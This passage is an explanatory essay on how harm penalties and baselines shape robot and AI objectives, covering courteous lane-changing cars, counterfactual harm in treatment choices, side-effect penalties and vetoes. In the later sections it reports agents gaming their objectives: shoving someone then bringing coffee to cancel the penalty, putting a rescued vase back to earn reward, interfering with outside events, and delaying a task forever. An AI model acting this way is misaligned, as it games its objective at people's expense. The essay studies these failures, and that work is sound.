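In a simulated lane change, all three gave the same baseline, in which the human driver continues undisturbed. With no courtesy term, the car cut in close and she had to brake. As the courtesy weight λ_c rose, the car left her a bigger gap, and when she was driving slightly faster, it merged behind her.

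The baselines led the robot car to behave differently when the human driver was turning right and the car was approaching from her left. If the car were absent or fully helpful, she could turn at once, so under either of those baselines it slowed down and let her go first. Under the baseline where the car carried on as before, she would have to slow down anyway, so it went first because this made her no worse off. This isn't necessarily rude, since ordinary traffic rules give the robot car priority if she is joining a main road.

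In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane, so it had to pull out into the path of an oncoming driver, with a third car behind it. With the fully helpful baseline and a high enough λ_c, the robot car backed up to stop the third car from getting in the driver's way, and went around the obstacle only after she had passed. A term meant to prevent inconvenience produced active help because the baseline assumed that help. The objective had no term for the third car, so blocking it carried no penalty. Sun and colleagues admit that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

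To find out whether people drive courteously, researchers took 153 recorded lane changes from Interstate 80 in California. They used 100 to learn the weights in a driver's cost function, once with a courtesy term and once without, and tested both versions on the other 53. The version with courtesy produced paths significantly closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

The learned courtesy weight was 98,900, relative to the weight on distance from the target lane, which the researchers fixed at 1. The terms have different units, and adding courtesy also raised the weight on jerky movement from 580 to 67,000, so the sizes of these weights are weak evidence of what drivers care about.

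The fit also doesn't show that drivers ignore benefits, because the researchers compared courtesy only with selfishness. In a lane change like the simulated one, the driver can't do better than to drive on undisturbed, which is the baseline, so the harm-only term and the plain sum lead to the same decisions. The recordings are therefore evidence that drivers give one another some weight, as Schwarting and colleagues also found, but probably not of which kind of term they use.

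A term called "courtesy" doesn't always penalise only harm. In *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, Ozkan and Ma (2021) define it as the squared difference between the following driver's speed and the speed limit. Their car incurs a penalty when that driver is slow, even if traffic further ahead is the cause, and the penalty is the same whether she drives 10 over the limit or 10 under.

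### The baseline as an ethical choice

The corridor figures give a different result for each of the three baselines.

| Baseline | b | Push past | Wait | Hold the door | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0 | 10 − 4w | 4 | 2 | Waits once w is above 1.5 |
| Robot fully helpful | 3 | 10 − 7w | 4 − 3w | 2 | Holds the door once w is above 8/7 |
| Robot carries on towards her | −4 | 10 | 4 | 2 | Pushes past at any weight |

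If the baseline is a fully helpful robot, the threshold is the same as under the plain sum. Nothing the robot can do would leave her above 3, so the formula differs from the plain sum only by subtracting 3w from every option. If the baseline is the robot carrying on, a shove would have happened anyway, so it is not penalised, and even setting w at a million would not protect her.

Choosing between these baselines means deciding what she is entitled to. She might be entitled to be left alone, to have the robot's help, or only to a chance to get out of its way. The law settles some of these questions on the road, but no such rule covers the corridor, and the company that owns the robot has an interest in the answer.

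Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, accept this openly. On their definition, an event harms someone if it causes her utility to fall below a default, which people may disagree about. In one of their examples, a program that reads brain scans misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the program's result with what a human radiologist would have found. The hospital replies that the program is more accurate overall, so using it was the best policy. The definition shows where the two sides disagree, which Beckers and colleagues regard as a merit.

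Beckers and colleagues also describe a case in which a simple comparison with inaction fails to identify the harm. A military drone bombs a refugee camp, but rebels would have killed the same refugees if it had not, so the bombing leaves them no worse off than inaction would have. Similarly, if a second robot were about to shove the person on crutches, her baseline would be −4 and the first robot could shove her without penalty. Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem by using a theory of causation that can hold some actual facts fixed. The rebels did not in fact attack, and if that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them.

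### Harm when outcomes are uncertain

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A risky one cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But half of the people whom the risky treatment kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the gentle one harms nobody. Doctors prefer the gentle treatment, but a program that only counts survivors would rate the two equally.

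Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the expected harm from the patient's utility, so a harm counts 1 + λ times and a benefit counts once. In the corridor, with w_H = 1 and waiting as the default, pushing past is worth 6 − 4λ and holding the door is worth 5, so the robot holds the door once λ is above a quarter. This rule is a compromise between the plain sum and the harm-only rule, and it still gives the robot a reason to help.

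As with a floor, it matters whether the robot counts harm before or after it averages outcomes. In the earlier lottery, which had a one-in-four chance of a shove, a rule based only on her average utility applies no penalty. A rule that penalises each possible shove subtracts w from the robot's average of 4, so the robot prefers to wait whenever w is positive.

Penalising each possible harm requires the machine to estimate who would have done better otherwise, which nobody can observe. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) tests such a penalty with data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The program chose among four types of drug combination, with a penalty of β times the probability that the patient would do worse than on a reference combination. Without the penalty, its estimated harm rate was 26.8% and its outcome score was 6.06. With the penalty, the harm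 rate fell to between 6.5% and 13% and the score to between 4.90 and 5.70. These figures vary with β and with an assumption about how each patient's results on two treatments are related, which the data cannot test because no patient takes both at once.

This penalty depends on how often patients do worse, however small the difference. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that counting harm this way can lead a hospital round in a circle. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

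| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover with side-effects, 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side-effects, 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet at least two thirds of its patients would have done better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

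Giving harm more weight does little to help. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the hospital rejects both changes and a sixth of its patients die. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce circular rankings. A harm-only robot with one fixed baseline also avoids circular rankings, because each of its options gets a single score. They arise when the baseline changes with every decision, as it does for a robot that measures harm relative to its last action.

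### Making amends, interfering and never finishing

Even with a fixed baseline, a robot can avoid the penalty in ways the designer did not intend. Suppose it shoves the person and then brings her a coffee that is worth 4 points to her. She ends up at 0, so the robot incurs no penalty. If it loses less than 6 points by bringing the coffee, this beats waiting, whatever the weight on the penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention that their harm-only agent might likewise cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it.

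The designer could penalise the robot for the shove when it happens and give it no credit for the coffee. But then the robot has no incentive to make amends. Once the person is on the floor, that is her new baseline, so handing back her crutches counts as a benefit and earns no credit.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a vase to illustrate the same difficulty. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock the vase over. Suppose the baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing from now on. Once the door is open, that baseline includes a broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the vase is intact and the robot closes the door.

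That second baseline can make a robot undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. They suggest rewarding the robot for as long as the vase is safe, rather than for removing it.

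The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the robot starts, but this makes the robot responsible for everything that changes afterwards. Suppose a fire-alarm test is about to lower the utility of the person in the corridor by 2 points. At w = 3, the robot would give up nearly 6 points to silence the alarm. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from the default course of action for a purpose other than the task.

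In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent earned extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. A dish was moving along a belt towards a person who would eat it. Once the dish was eaten, no task could involve it, so the agent took it off the belt every time. When the extra reward excluded tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the agent left the dish alone. In a version that used a neural network to approximate the extra reward, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

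Krakovna and colleagues prove that this correction removes the motive to interfere when nothing in the environment is random. They leave the choice of baseline to others, and even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. For a car on a motorway, it could mean holding its speed, braking or switching itself off.

A robot may also postpone the penalty forever, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found with rewards that arrive only at the end of a task. Suppose the robot has knocked someone over and will lose 12 points when it delivers its parcel. If it loses a point for each step it delays, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, it loses only 10 points by delaying forever. It will never deliver the parcel unless the delivery is worth more than 2 points.

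Their harm-only reward can have this effect on an agent that has done no harm. It adds the other party's prospects, capped at their starting level, without subtracting that level. If those prospects are −25 throughout, finishing lowers the agent's reward by 25 times the weight. Subtracting the baseline, as the corridor formula does, removes this penalty for agents that have done no harm. Penalising harm as it happens would also remove a harmful agent's reason to linger, but it would remove that agent's reason to make amends too.

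### Whose future the machine protects

The sushi agent's extra reward depended on what the agent itself could still do. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, similarly penalises actions that change the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Such methods are convenient because the designer doesn't have to know what anyone wants. They stop a robot from breaking a vase because the robot might later have to put flowers in it.

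A robot can keep all its own options while taking away someone else's. If it locks a corridor door and keeps the key, it can still go anywhere, but a person on crutches can't. For this reason, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use estimates of other parties' prospects.

Alamdari and colleagues illustrate what consideration requires with a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. It should clean up, leave some milk for others and keep allergens away from other people's food. A robot that protected only its own future cooking might do the cleaning and save the milk, because it will need a clean pan and some milk tomorrow. It would have no such reason to avoid leaving traces of nuts, which don't affect its cooking but might kill one of the students.

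Protecting other people's welfare brings back the problem of finding out what is good for them. The side-effect methods avoid that problem, but they protect people only as far as harming them also limits the robot. A designer could reasonably use both approaches, preserving the robot's own options as a rough safeguard for things nobody thought to mention.

### Work since 2025

Researchers still disagree about the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative effects and resets the baseline at every step, so inaction never incurs a penalty. Such an agent would presumably leave the front door open and let the wind break a vase. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the agent taking no action as the usual reference point in this research.

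The way designers set the weight has changed more. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that starts from attainable utility preservation but adjusts the weight while the system runs, with guarantees on how often the system breaks the limit. In the corridor, a designer could choose an acceptable rate of shoves instead of a value for w. Li and colleagues similarly show that each value of their β corresponds to a cap on the harm rate. A rate is easier to discuss with the people who use the corridor, but someone still has to choose it. It also includes only the shoves that the chosen baseline treats as harm.

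The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) replaces the penalty with a veto. Balogh shows that a fixed penalty can be enough only if there is a limit to how much the machine can gain. For example, the robot whose gains were a thousand times larger would push past until w reached 1,500. A veto, like a floor, holds however much the machine could gain.

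Balogh also draws the line between harm and failing to help in a different place. In his small simulated world, people ask for water, and the machine can bring it or do a task of its own. Poisoning someone is graded 0, ignoring a request until it is too late 0.2, and anything harmless 1. The veto normally excludes everything below 0.5, so the machine has to help people who ask but need not help anyone else. The veto also covers later harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the machine must replace it at once, because continuing its own task would do no immediate harm but would leave too little time to fetch clean water.

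In his tests, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The guarantees hold only for worlds the designer has described in advance. The world with the water has 27 kinds of situation, far fewer than a hospital corridor.

A rule based on requests would suit the person on crutches fairly well. She could ask the robot to hold the door, and it would otherwise leave her alone. The rule would do less for someone who cannot ask, such as the person having the heart attack, unless the robot asked first. Penalties may not teach it to ask first. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on small language models that learned from examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact a user meant.
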